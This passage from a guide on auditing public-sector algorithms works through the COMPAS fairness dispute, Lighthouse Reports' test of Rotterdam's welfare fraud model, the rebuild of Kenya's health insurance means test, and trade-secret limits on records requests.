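ProPublica and Northpointe were using different fractions from the same four counts, and simple algebra connects those fractions. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Write PPV for precision (statisticians call it positive predictive value), FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The program flags some people rightly and some wrongly:

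Right flags = p × N × (1 − FNR)

Wrong flags = (1 − p) × N × FPR

By the definition of precision, wrong flags divided by right flags equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting the two counts into that ratio, cancelling N and solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The Broward figures fit, as they must:

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

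White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

In the formula, the gap comes from three factors. The odds of a new arrest, p / (1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, 72 percent compared with 52 percent for white defendants, which multiplies the gap by 1.38. Slightly better precision for Black defendants reduces it a little. Base rates therefore directly account for much of the gap, but not all of it.

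Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) used this identity to show that the dispute had no technical fix. If precision is the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups. If the false negative rates were also equal, p / (1 − p) would be the only part of the formula that differed, so the false positive rates would differ too. The only exception is a program that never flags anyone wrongly. Moving the cut-off doesn't help as long as precision stays equal.

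Precision and both error rates could not all be equal for Black and white defendants, and Alexandra Chouldechova works out the consequences of each choice. If Northpointe had matched both precision and the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white levels, COMPAS would have missed about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group, because even a small difference in precision makes it possible to bring the error rates much closer together. But separate cut-offs by race would mean treating defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

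She also shows why the error rates matter even if precision is equal. If a rule held defendants for 30 extra days when COMPAS rated them higher risk, then among people who would not have reoffended, the average Black defendant would serve 30 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 6.4 days, more than the average white defendant. This difference would exist even if Northpointe's figures were entirely correct.

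### The same result for scores

COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10, and the yes-or-no flag was ProPublica's simplification. One might hope that the conflict disappears when the judge sees the full score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They treat a score as a probability and ask for three things:

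- Calibration: of the people in each group who get a score of 30 percent, 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance among people who reoffend: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance among people who do not reoffend: their average score is the same in both groups.

All three can hold only if the two groups have the same base rate or the program predicts perfectly. Let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of people who don't, and suppose each is the same in both groups. The average score in a group with base rate p is then p × a + (1 − p) × b. Calibration requires this average to equal p, because the scores have to add up to the number of people who reoffend. If the groups have different base rates, this can be true for both only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means everyone who reoffends has a score of 100 percent and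 everyone else has a score of zero.

Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Neither was true of COMPAS. It ranked the riskier of two randomly chosen defendants higher about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's unaided estimate, so abandoning the software wouldn't remove the conflict. It proves that some gap had to exist in Broward, but it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair, as people sometimes assume. Whether a gap of 45 percent to 23 percent is acceptable when an error may mean time in jail is a moral question, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend an answer.

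### A mistake in the data

ProPublica put its data and calculations online, and they became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. No one reported a serious error in them until three years later.

The reporters stopped collecting criminal records on 1 April 2016. Anyone whom the county scored after 1 April 2014 therefore had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out of the two-year table. ProPublica left out those with no new arrest but kept those with one. Barenstein found the problem by plotting the assessment dates. The table includes 998 people scored after 1 April 2014, all with new arrests. Removing them lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

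| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated using only people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra people had much the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders.

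The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's defence, because the company had used the same faulty file without noticing the error. In the corrected data, the difference in precision between the groups grows from four points to six, and about half the white defendants rated higher-risk had no new arrest within two years. The earlier precision figures of 63 and 59 percent, and the old base rates, are too high.

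### Arrests, in one county

Arrest records miss some new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people in the "not arrested again" rows must have committed offences without getting caught. This would matter less if police caught Black and white offenders at the same rate. If they caught Black offenders more often, the true base rates would be closer together than the table suggests, and some of the 349 white "false positives" would be correct predictions.

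ProPublica's table is a good test of how well COMPAS predicted arrests, but it is less reliable for crime, because it misses people who reoffended without being caught. Northpointe's figures have the same problem, since precision depends on the same arrests. Without knowing who went uncaught, it's hard to say whether a correction would widen or narrow the racial gap.

The scores may also have affected the outcomes. Barenstein cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill, who found that judges sometimes used COMPAS to guide bail decisions and that longer detention before trial affected whether people reoffended. In those cases, ProPublica was testing the scores against outcomes they had helped to produce.

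Some critics thought ProPublica had tested the wrong scale. In a 2016 rejoinder, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp pointed out that the recidivism score may be better suited to probation decisions than to bail. The separate score for failing to appear in court, which ProPublica didn't analyse, sounds closer to what a bail judge needs. Still, Broward used the recidivism score before trial, and it seems fair to test a tool as officials used it.

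The numbers don't transfer easily to other places. Northpointe set the 1-to-10 scale against a local population, so a 7 in Broward need not represent the same risk as a 7 elsewhere. The county also didn't use the separate version of COMPAS that Northpointe offered for women. Among people with a high score, 47.5 percent of the women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men, so a judge who took a high score to mean the same risk for both would have overestimated the risk from women. The reporters also searched only Florida records, so they could easily have counted a defendant who moved to Georgia and was arrested there as someone who hadn't reoffended.

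### Whether race raised the score

The error rates show an unequal outcome, and ProPublica also looked for unequal treatment. The reporters couldn't run COMPAS on an altered file, so they used a statistical model called logistic regression. It estimated how the odds of a medium or high score changed with race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether police arrested the person again.

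ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, other things being equal, but that figure describes one kind of defendant and the story applied it to all of them. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, the chance of a medium or high score calculated from the published coefficients is about 18 percent. For a Black man of the same age and record it is about 26 percent, which is 45 percent more. With five prior offences, the chances are about 45 and 57 percent, a relative difference of about a quarter.

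*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) disputes this part of the audit. The researchers tried to reconstruct some of the formula from ProPublica's data and extra probation records. Northpointe had described the score as a weighted sum in which age has a linear effect. To check this, they looked at the lowest raw score at each age, which generally belonged to people with no criminal history before the current arrest. These scores would lie on a straight line if Northpointe's description were right, but they fell steeply up to about age 33, more slowly up to 50 and more slowly still after that. When the researchers subtracted this curve from the scores, the remainder did not necessarily depend on race. They concluded that ProPublica had mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race.

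The criticism fits Chouldechova's regression better than the one ProPublica published, which sorted people into three age bands instead of assuming a straight line. Chouldechova entered age as a straight line when she estimated that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after adjustment. But ProPublica's bands are also crude, because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although the reconstructed curve falls a long way between the two. If the Black defendants within a band were younger than the white ones, the regression would attribute part of the effect of age to race. ProPublica also calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the assessment date, so some people were in the wrong band.

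The reconstruction also has weaknesses. Rudin and colleagues used data from only 100 people to fit the age curve for the general score. They had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on drug and alcohol use. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses. Missing items are a problem for ProPublica's regression too. If Black defendants in Broward were more often out of work, a question about jobs could raise their scores, and the difference would appear as an effect of race in a regression that lacks this question.

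Neither analysis settles whether COMPAS treated defendants differently when only their race differed. The more useful result from Rudin and colleagues is a model that predicts reoffending from age alone. By ProPublica's measure, it was as unfair as COMPAS, so the gap in COMPAS's error rates doesn't show that race went into its formula, though the people it wrongly flagged are harmed either way.

### What the county could not hand over

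Broward could release the scores because it held them, but the formula belonged to Northpointe. According to *Machine Bias*, the company gave ProPublica the basics of the formula the day before publication, including that it used education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. The number of inputs was also disputed. ProPublica said the scores were derived from 137 questions. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study, the company stated that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

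This secrecy also makes individual mistakes hard to catch. Rudin and colleagues found many people in the Broward data with long criminal histories and low scores. Some of these scores may result from typing errors, and others may be what the formula produces from correct data. Neither an outsider nor the defendant can tell which. Rudin and colleagues therefore argue that the debate over definitions of fairness has distracted people from the simpler demand for a formula that anyone can check. Researchers had already built models from age and past crimes that predicted reoffending in Broward as well as more complicated models did.

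Scores and arrest records also couldn't show what a judge made of a score in a particular case. Cowgill found that decisions changed around the boundaries between low, medium and high, so the labels had some influence. But a judge may also ignore a score. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of hearings in New York at which the board denied parole, and in 85 percent of them the person had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. These cases show that a low score didn't guarantee release, but the sample wasn't representative and included only denials, so it can't show how much the scores mattered overall.

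Two months after ProPublica's story, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a sentencing judge may use a score whose formula the defendant cannot see. Eric Loomis argued that using such a score violated his right to due process. The court unanimously ruled against him, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A judge may consider a COMPAS score as a relevant factor, but it "cannot be determinative".

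The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still uses COMPAS to assess each person's risk of reoffending from intake onward, according to its report for the 2025 fiscal year. The results influence which programs people enter and how the department supervises them after release.

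## Running or rebuilding a government model in Rotterdam and Kenya

ProPublica could not change the race on a defendant's file and rerun COMPAS, because Northpointe did not disclose the formula. Seven years later, reporters in Rotterdam ran that kind of experiment on a program that picked welfare recipients for fraud investigations, because the city had given them the working model. Reporters in Kenya received only part of the model that sets health insurance premiums there, so they built and tested a copy.

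### How the reporters got Rotterdam's model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. In 2017 the city began ranking them by how likely they were to be breaking the benefit rules, as estimated by a model from the consultancy Accenture. People near the top of the list could expect an investigation, which for some meant a check of their bank statements and for others a home visit. Lighthouse Reports says investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes during these visits. Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a Rotterdam alderman said there was no bias in the model's input or output, so the reporters had specific claims to test.

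Rotterdam first released the code, a list of the variables and its own evaluations. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, a joint investigation with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, describes a partial audit of this material. Nobody could calculate a score without the model file, which the city withheld for a year, saying cheats could use it. In separate talks, officials offered to create artificial data from which the reporters could train a similar model. They also offered a computer in the "basement", cut off from any network, where the reporters could run tests on the real data and take away only the totals. According to the Lighthouse guide, the city backed out each time.

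An independent committee heard the appeal in September 2022, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF. Days later, officials invited the reporters to city hall and agreed to hand over the file. The reporters credit their informal negotiations for this. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the main story from the joint investigation, mentions the prospect of court action. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said Rotterdam wanted to be open and to learn from others. None of the dozens of other cities that Lighthouse contacted disclosed as much to it.

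Rotterdam released the training data by mistake. The city had refused to share them, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of bar charts showing how often each value occurred. The code behind the charts contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said "this should not have happened" and asked Lighthouse to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters kept the records under restricted access for the analysis and planned to delete them after publication. They could have tested the model without the real records, but using them made the test more robust.

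### 315 inputs and 500 trees

The model takes 315 inputs about each person and produces a score between 0 and 1. It is a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests and outputs a number. The first tree makes a rough estimate, and each later tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The program combines the 500 numbers and scales the result into a score.

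A question's effect depends on the answers before it, so being a woman or having children has no fixed weight in the model and can raise one person's score while lowering another's. The reporters therefore couldn't learn how the model treated women by reading the variable list, and had to run profiles of people through it.

Reading did expose some bad design. According to WIRED, 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments. The program turned a written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a compliment. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the comments went into a fraud score. Half the people in the data had their language coded as 0, and the city did not know what that code meant.

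The model also lacked good training examples. Its training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule, deliberately or by mistake. Among people picked at random, the share was about 21 percent. The city had chosen some of the 12,707 at random and others through anonymous tips or sweeps of a whole category, such as all the men in one postal area. Patterns the model learned could therefore reflect how the city had chosen its cases.

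People under 27 were the most underrepresented group. A representative dataset of that size would have included about 880 of them, but this one had 52. Age was by far the model's most important input, yet its effect at the young end was based on only those 52 people. Younger people got higher scores, and when Lighthouse Reports changed only the age, the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559.

Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of selected people who had broken a rule, the model's selections included about 32 rule-breakers per 100 people, compared with 21 under random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is harsher than the city's figure supports, but a model that is wrong about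 two in three of the people it selects is still a weak reason to search someone's home.

### The copying test

The reporters had to decide what counted as being flagged. The city ranked everyone and usually investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores, skipping some whom it had checked recently. Its code contained a fairness check that counted how many members of each group scored in the top tenth. The city said it never ran this check, although it ran similar ones. Lighthouse used the same cutoff, so "flagged" in its results means a score in the top tenth, which made an investigation likely but not certain.

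The reporters then made two comparisons for each trait. One takes the people in the training data as they are and compares, say, the women with the men. This tests statistical parity, and a gap may come from anything else that differs between the groups. The other comparison isolates the trait by copying the data:

1. Make two copies of the whole dataset.
2. Record everyone in one copy as a man and everyone in the other as a woman, and leave the other inputs alone.
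3. Run both copies through the model, so that each person gets two scores.
4. Work out what share of each copy is above the line, and divide one share by the other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the cutoff for being flagged is 0.60 and a recipient scores 0.58 when recorded as a man and 0.61 when recorded as a woman. Nothing else in the file has changed, so the recorded sex alone determines whether the model flags this person. Across the whole dataset, men were flagged at 0.90 times the normal rate of 10 percent and women at 1.13 times. That is about 9 percent of the all-male copy and 11.3 percent of the all-female copy, which makes women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

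This is a paired test with more than 12,000 pairs, and each pair matches perfectly, which human testers in housing inspections never could. But many inputs depend on each other. For example, a person recorded as childless can't also have two children. The reporters found more than 130 such rules in the code and data and changed the linked inputs together. About 20 inputs concerned language. When the reporters set all the Dutch-skill inputs to "poor" in one copy and "good" in the other, the model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch.

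The two comparisons can give quite different answers.

| Trait | Recipients as they are | Same recipients, only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Having children | A little over twice as likely to be flagged as people without children | With one child, 1.09 times the normal 10 percent |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely as people who passed 720 days earlier |

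Parents were flagged much more often, mostly because of things that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Parenthood itself explains only a little of the gap. In contrast, being recorded as a woman directly raised a person's score, but something else about the women in the data, perhaps better Dutch, partly offset the increase.

The reporters repeated the tests on an artificial dataset with similar statistical patterns, in case the results depended on using people from the model's training data. On the artificial data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women in the plain comparison, but the copying test still showed a penalty for being a woman. A reporter who had only a spreadsheet of scores might have concluded that the model disadvantaged men.

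The model had no input for ethnic origin, so the reporters could not test the effect of ethnicity by changing it. They argued that poor Dutch was a proxy, and they had decent evidence. Nationally, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51 percent of those on municipal benefits and people with a Western one only 9 percent, so a recipient with weak Dutch is more likely to have a non-Western background. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. But Rotterdam refused to give its own breakdown, and people it recorded as Turkish speakers were under-represented among those flagged. The test proves that the model penalised weak Dutch, but how heavily this fell on each ethnic group can only be estimated.

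### Adding traits together

The Rotterdam model has 315 inputs, too many to test every combination. The reporters chose which combinations to test partly from more than a dozen interviews with people who had been through fraud investigations. They changed every record in the dataset to describe a migrant mother, then a single Dutch man, and found that the mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged. Over 26 percent of the migrant-mother records scored above the threshold for being flagged. That threshold came from the training data, where scores run high. With a lower threshold that approximated the city's whole welfare population, the share was nearly half.

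WIRED illustrated the same effect with a queue of 30,000 people, in which everyone above place 27,000 risks an investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam is at 16,815. Changing the person's sex to female adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267 and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. With all four changes, the profile is that of a struggling single mother at about place 28,700.

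These places are approximate. Lighthouse did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients, so it generated random scores with the average and spread that the city supplied, and ranked its invented people among them. The number of places each change adds also depends on the order of the changes, because a trait's effect in the decision trees depends on the person's other traits. If the reporters had added the unpaid bills first, the bills might have moved the person by more or less than 1,959 places.

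### What running the model could not settle

The leaked records did not include the outcome labels, and the city refused to release them, so Lighthouse Reports could not calculate the error rates that ProPublica had calculated for COMPAS. If investigators had found more violations among women, the model's higher scores for women might have been accurate on average, although selecting people by sex could still be illegal. Otherwise, the model was wrong about women. Only Rotterdam could check, and even its records would reflect whom it had chosen to investigate.

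The unrepresentative data affect the size of a ratio such as 2.22, which depends on who is in the dataset and where the cut-off is set. The reporters tried other cut-offs and got similar results. But if a person's score rises when only the recorded sex changes, the model is using sex, whether or not the sample is representative.

A more awkward problem is that setting everyone's age to 65 and then giving everyone a small child creates people the city would almost never meet. A decision tree can return a strange number for a case unlike any in its training data. The reporters got similar results on artificial data, but this is only partly reassuring because they altered those people in the same way.

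Rotterdam also rebuilt the model every year. The file was the last version the city used, from 2020 and 2021, and about 70 percent of its variables matched those of 2017 and 2018. A woman investigated in 2018 can't use the audit to prove that her sex raised her score that year, but it gives her a good reason to ask whether it did.

Reporters gave Rotterdam three weeks to respond to the findings, far longer than usual, and the city accepted them. It said that its own tests had shown similar bias and that it had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy.

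The official description of the model is still hard to reconcile with the file. In its machine-translated English version, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, lists age among the kinds of information the algorithm did not process. But age was the most important input in the model Lighthouse ran, and the city's own internal evaluations had ranked it first.

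### Predicting income from a roof and a radio

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) launched a public health insurance scheme in October 2024. Households without a salaried job have to pay 2.75 percent of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. About 83 percent of the workforce has no payslip, so the authority predicts income from a form with questions about what the roof is made of, what kind of toilet the household has, and whether anyone owns a radio or a bicycle.

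Economists call this a proxy means test. Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped formalise the method in the 1990s as a way to choose who should receive aid in countries with few income records. Kenya uses it to decide what nearly everyone outside formal employment must pay.

The government published a formula in its official gazette in March 2024, but it referred only to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators". In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative newsroom working with Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian, asked the authority for the variables and their weights. The authority did not answer until the Ombudsman ordered it to. According to the newsroom's story in The Elephant, the authority then sent a 10-page document that gave the regression formula and the 43 variables, and named the 2021 household survey as the training data, but left out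 the weights.

### Refitting the regression

The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each answer by a weight and adds up the results:

log(consumption per person) = constant + weight 1 × answer 1 + … + weight 43 × answer 43

Consumption is the value of the goods and services a household uses. Survey researchers prefer it to income because people report their spending more reliably. The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the calculation. The model uses one set of weights for towns and another for the countryside.

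Nobody can use the formula to calculate a premium without the weights. But the authority named its method, ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. Normally only one set of weights does this for a given dataset and list of variables, so anyone who repeats the calculation with them should get the same weights. This isn't true of models whose training involves random choices.

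The survey covered about 17,000 households, and the national statistics bureau keeps it in a public catalogue. Lighthouse Reports explains how the team matched the 43 variables to the survey questions, obtained some missing ones from the bureau and separated urban from rural households. The team then fitted each regression on an apparently random 80 percent of the households and kept the other 20 percent for testing. A model can pick up quirks of the households it was fitted to, so testing it on the same households can overstate its accuracy.

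The reporters could compare the copy's predictions for the held-out households with the consumption the bureau had recorded. Rob Arthur's reconstruction in Chicago started from the police's finished scores, but the Kenya team had no scores and instead repeated the authority's training step.

The copy had an R-squared of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. A value of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean the form predicted no better than assigning every household the average. The answers therefore contain information about wealth. But the copy predicted only 16 percent of the poorest households correctly and overestimated the wealth of 80 percent of them. It underestimated the wealth of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest households.

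Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) illustrates the formula with a receipt for a farming family that earns 11,000 shillings a month but is predicted to earn 18,500. Owning a phone adds 2,970 shillings to the prediction and electricity adds 2,139, while an iron roof subtracts 1,710. At 2.75 percent, the family would pay about 509 shillings a month instead of the 303 it would owe on its actual income. The receipt is a simplification. The formula adds logarithms, so each answer raises or lowers the prediction by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

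### Why the poorest come out too rich

Two rural families may have the same roof, radio and schooling, but one has steady work and the other has just lost its harvest. Their forms are identical, so the model gives them the same prediction. Least squares puts that prediction between their actual figures, which makes it too low for the first family and too high for the second. The poorest households in a survey are disproportionately like the second family, with bad luck that the form doesn't record.

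R-squared also measures how strongly predictions are pulled toward the average. In the data used to fit a regression, the best-fitting line of predicted against actual values puts a household's prediction at only R-squared times its actual distance from the average. With the rural figure of 0.46, a household 1 unit below average on the logarithmic scale gets a prediction about 0.46 units below.

Suppose a typical rural household consumes 8,000 shillings a month per person. A household that consumes half as much, 4,000, would on average get a prediction of 8,000 × 0.5^0.46, or about 5,800, and pay 45 percent too much. One that consumes 16,000 would get about 11,000 and pay 31 percent too little. With the urban R-squared of 0.66, the poorer household's prediction would be about 5,100. Better questions would reduce this pull toward the middle, which would disappear only if the predictions were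 perfect.

This can happen even if nobody designed the formula against the poor and its predictions are right on average for everyone who gives the same answers. An official and a poor family can both be correct about the same model, because the official checks whether a given prediction is right on average, while the family looks at what households with its real income have to pay. The two sides in the dispute over COMPAS differed in the same way.

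A deliberate choice may have added to the effect of the arithmetic. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government preferred to classify rich people correctly, even if more poor people would be overcharged. He reasoned that a rich person with a low bill would never complain, whereas a poor person with a high one could appeal. An engineer also recalled the government asking for a version with "a higher yield". These claims rest on the interviews. The refitted regression can't confirm Khaoya's account, since plain least squares treats errors of the same size alike in either direction.

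The reporters also checked what share of poor households the copy failed to recognise as poor. Researchers on means tests call this the exclusion error, which is the false negative rate when "poor" is the predicted condition. Among the poorest 40 percent of households, the copy placed 39 percent above that group, and among the poorest quarter, it placed more than half too high. An Australian government report had found rates from 44 to 71 percent for similar tests in four countries, so Kenya's model is not unusually bad for its kind, although the studies may draw the poverty line differently.

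The model was most likely to miss poor households that looked unlike other poor households. Homes with electricity are less often poor, so the model was more likely to miss a poor family with electricity than one without. The same was true of poor households made up mostly of women and those whose head had finished secondary school.

### The consultants' changes

IDinsight, a consultancy the authority had hired to evaluate the model, warned the authority just before the launch that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The consultants thought the survey was out of date and said it had very few data points from the poorest areas. That criticism affects the reporters' test too, because their held-out households came from the same survey.

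IDinsight proposed a different design. One model would sort households into low, middle and high income, and further models would then place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would override some results, for example by moving every household with a retired head into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight estimated that this would improve predictions for low-income households by 7 percent.

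The reporters rebuilt this version too and found the opposite. It put 47 percent of low-income households in the right band, compared with 54 percent for the simpler regression. The disagreement may come partly from the data, since IDinsight had carried out its own survey while the reporters tested on the 2021 survey. The reporters' result is good evidence that the changes did not fix the problem in the official data, but weaker evidence about Kenyan households in 2024.

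It also isn't clear which version the authority uses. IDinsight said it delivered its code by the end of September 2024. More than a year later, the authority described the older regression in its answer to the reporters. Neither the authority nor Safaricom, the telecoms company that was supposed to help implement the changes, answered questions about this.

### The authority's defence

The authority did not answer the reporters' questions before they published on 4 May 2026, but it issued a statement two days later. Bosire reports it in most detail in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. The authority argued that the old insurance fund had been less fair, because some informal workers paid up to 5 percent of their income while high earners paid as little as 0.17 percent. It called proxy means testing a recognised method, used in Colombia and Indonesia,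 and said that anyone wrongly assessed could ask for a review.

The authority's main figure was that 92 percent of informal households have an assessed contribution of 850 shillings a month or less. That makes the scheme sound less alarming than the posts about premiums of several thousand shillings. But it doesn't refute the finding that the poorest are overcharged, because the 92 percent includes the farming family who should have paid 303 shillings and would pay 509. To rebut that finding, the authority would have to compare premiums with what households actually earn or consume.

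The point about Colombia and Indonesia is also weaker than it sounds, because the authority described those countries as using the method to identify people for support. An error there can deprive a poor family of a benefit, while in Kenya it can also leave them with a bill. The comparison with the old fund is fairer, and the reporters could not rebut it because they did not test whether a flat fee or any other system would have treated poor households better.

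A working appeals process could correct some errors. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a woman in Nairobi who struggled to pay during her pregnancy, used the automated appeal line, and was refused without a reason. One case can't show how often that happens. The authority has since promised a simpler, faster process, and Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reports that it will also refine the tool as more household data come in. Africa Uncensored replied that the authority's statement neither refuted its findings nor addressed its questions, according to People Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026).

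### An original compared with a copy

The two teams lacked opposite things.

| | Rotterdam | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Model that produces the official scores | Yes, the 2020–21 version | No, only the formula and variables |
| Training data | Yes, by mistake | Yes, from the statistics bureau |
| Correct answers to compare with | No | Yes, recorded consumption |
| Main result | Changing a trait changed the score | Predictions were too high for the poor |

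The Rotterdam reporters ran the city's own model, so they could say that it gave a person a higher score for being a woman, and officials couldn't blame the result on an inaccurate copy. But the reporters couldn't say whether it wrongly flagged more women. The Kenya team could measure mistakes, but only those of a model they had fitted themselves. The authority may have cleaned the survey differently, filled in missing answers or adjusted the predictions afterwards. It also says it takes some answers from government databases, while the survey relied on interviews.

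These differences cast more doubt on some of the Kenyan findings than on others. Any linear regression with an R-squared around 0.5 will pull its estimates for the poor and the rich towards the middle, so the general pattern would persist even if the data changed considerably. The exact figures of 80 percent and 39 percent could easily move by a few points. Findings about single households are the least certain. For example, the copy would charge an elderly farmer in Murang'a County more than 2.5 times the right amount, but a small change in a few weights could alter his bill considerably.

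Copies of complicated models deserve more suspicion. For *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Cato Versluis (2025) trained models like Rotterdam's using artificial data and code that Lighthouse had published. Small changes to the inputs or their weighting substantially changed how often the vulnerable profiles landed in the top tenth. Versluis was looking for ways to reduce bias and did not try to reproduce the city's exact model. But the result suggests that if Rotterdam had released only the artificial data it had offered, the city could easily have dismissed a ratio of 1.25 for women in the journalists' own model.

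Reporters can check a rebuilt model against anything known about the original. Academics at three universities reviewed the Kenyan rebuild, and Lighthouse Reports found that its R-squared values were close to those in a working paper on a similar tool, co-written by someone who had worked on the authority's system. The paper was apparently the one by Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025), in *Social protection in Kenya*. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya had withdrawn it by the end of May 2026 without giving a public reason.

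That check is weaker than it first appears, because two models with a similar R-squared can make mistakes about different people. According to the abstract of *Social protection in Kenya*, the researchers used lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weights and drops weak variables, while the authority told the reporters it used ordinary least squares. The abstract also gives an exclusion error of 25.9 percent for the poorest 40 percent of households, compared with the reporters' 39 percent, though the two teams may have counted errors differently.

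The people who register could provide a better check, since each of them knows their answers on the form and the resulting premium. Reporters could run a few hundred of these forms through the copy. If the premiums matched, the authority could hardly argue that the copy was wrong. If they didn't, the mismatches might show whether the authority had adopted the consultants' rules.

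## When public bodies refuse to release records

Open-records laws usually give everyone a right to official documents, with listed exceptions. An agency that wants to keep an algorithm secret has to rely on one of these, and the requester's best reply depends on which. For algorithms, the most common exceptions protect company secrets, computer security, personal data and fraud detection. Agencies may also answer that the record doesn't exist, or take so long that it is out of date when it arrives.

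### Trade secrets and vendor contracts

The US Freedom of Information Act covers records that a federal agency controls. Courts judge control mainly by whether the agency used, read or relied on a record, so the act can cover software written by a company. But Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from someone else.

*Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) describes how the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information grew. Under an influential 1974 appeals court ruling, an agency could withhold commercial information if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, decided in June 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm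 test because it found no basis for it in the act's wording. An agency can now withhold commercial information if the company customarily and actually keeps it secret and the government promised to do the same.

Under the old test, a reporter could argue that no rival would gain much from a list of the inputs to a risk score. Now the agency can cite a confidentiality clause in a contract it signed.

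Agencies normally warn a vendor when someone requests its confidential information, and the vendor can then file a "reverse FOIA" suit to block the release. The requester may also sue if the agency refuses, but the vendor probably has better lawyers.

There is a decent case for some secrecy. A company that spent years on its software could lose much of its investment if competitors could get the code through a records request, and fewer companies might then bid for public work. Bloch-Wehba replies that Congress wrote the exemption for information businesses submit to the government, such as sales statistics and customer lists, and that there is little evidence it meant to cover the government's methods for making decisions about people's rights. The law's purpose supports her argument better than its wording does, and in 2019 the Supreme Court relied on the wording. Courts had rarely ruled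 on requests for decision-making software when she wrote.

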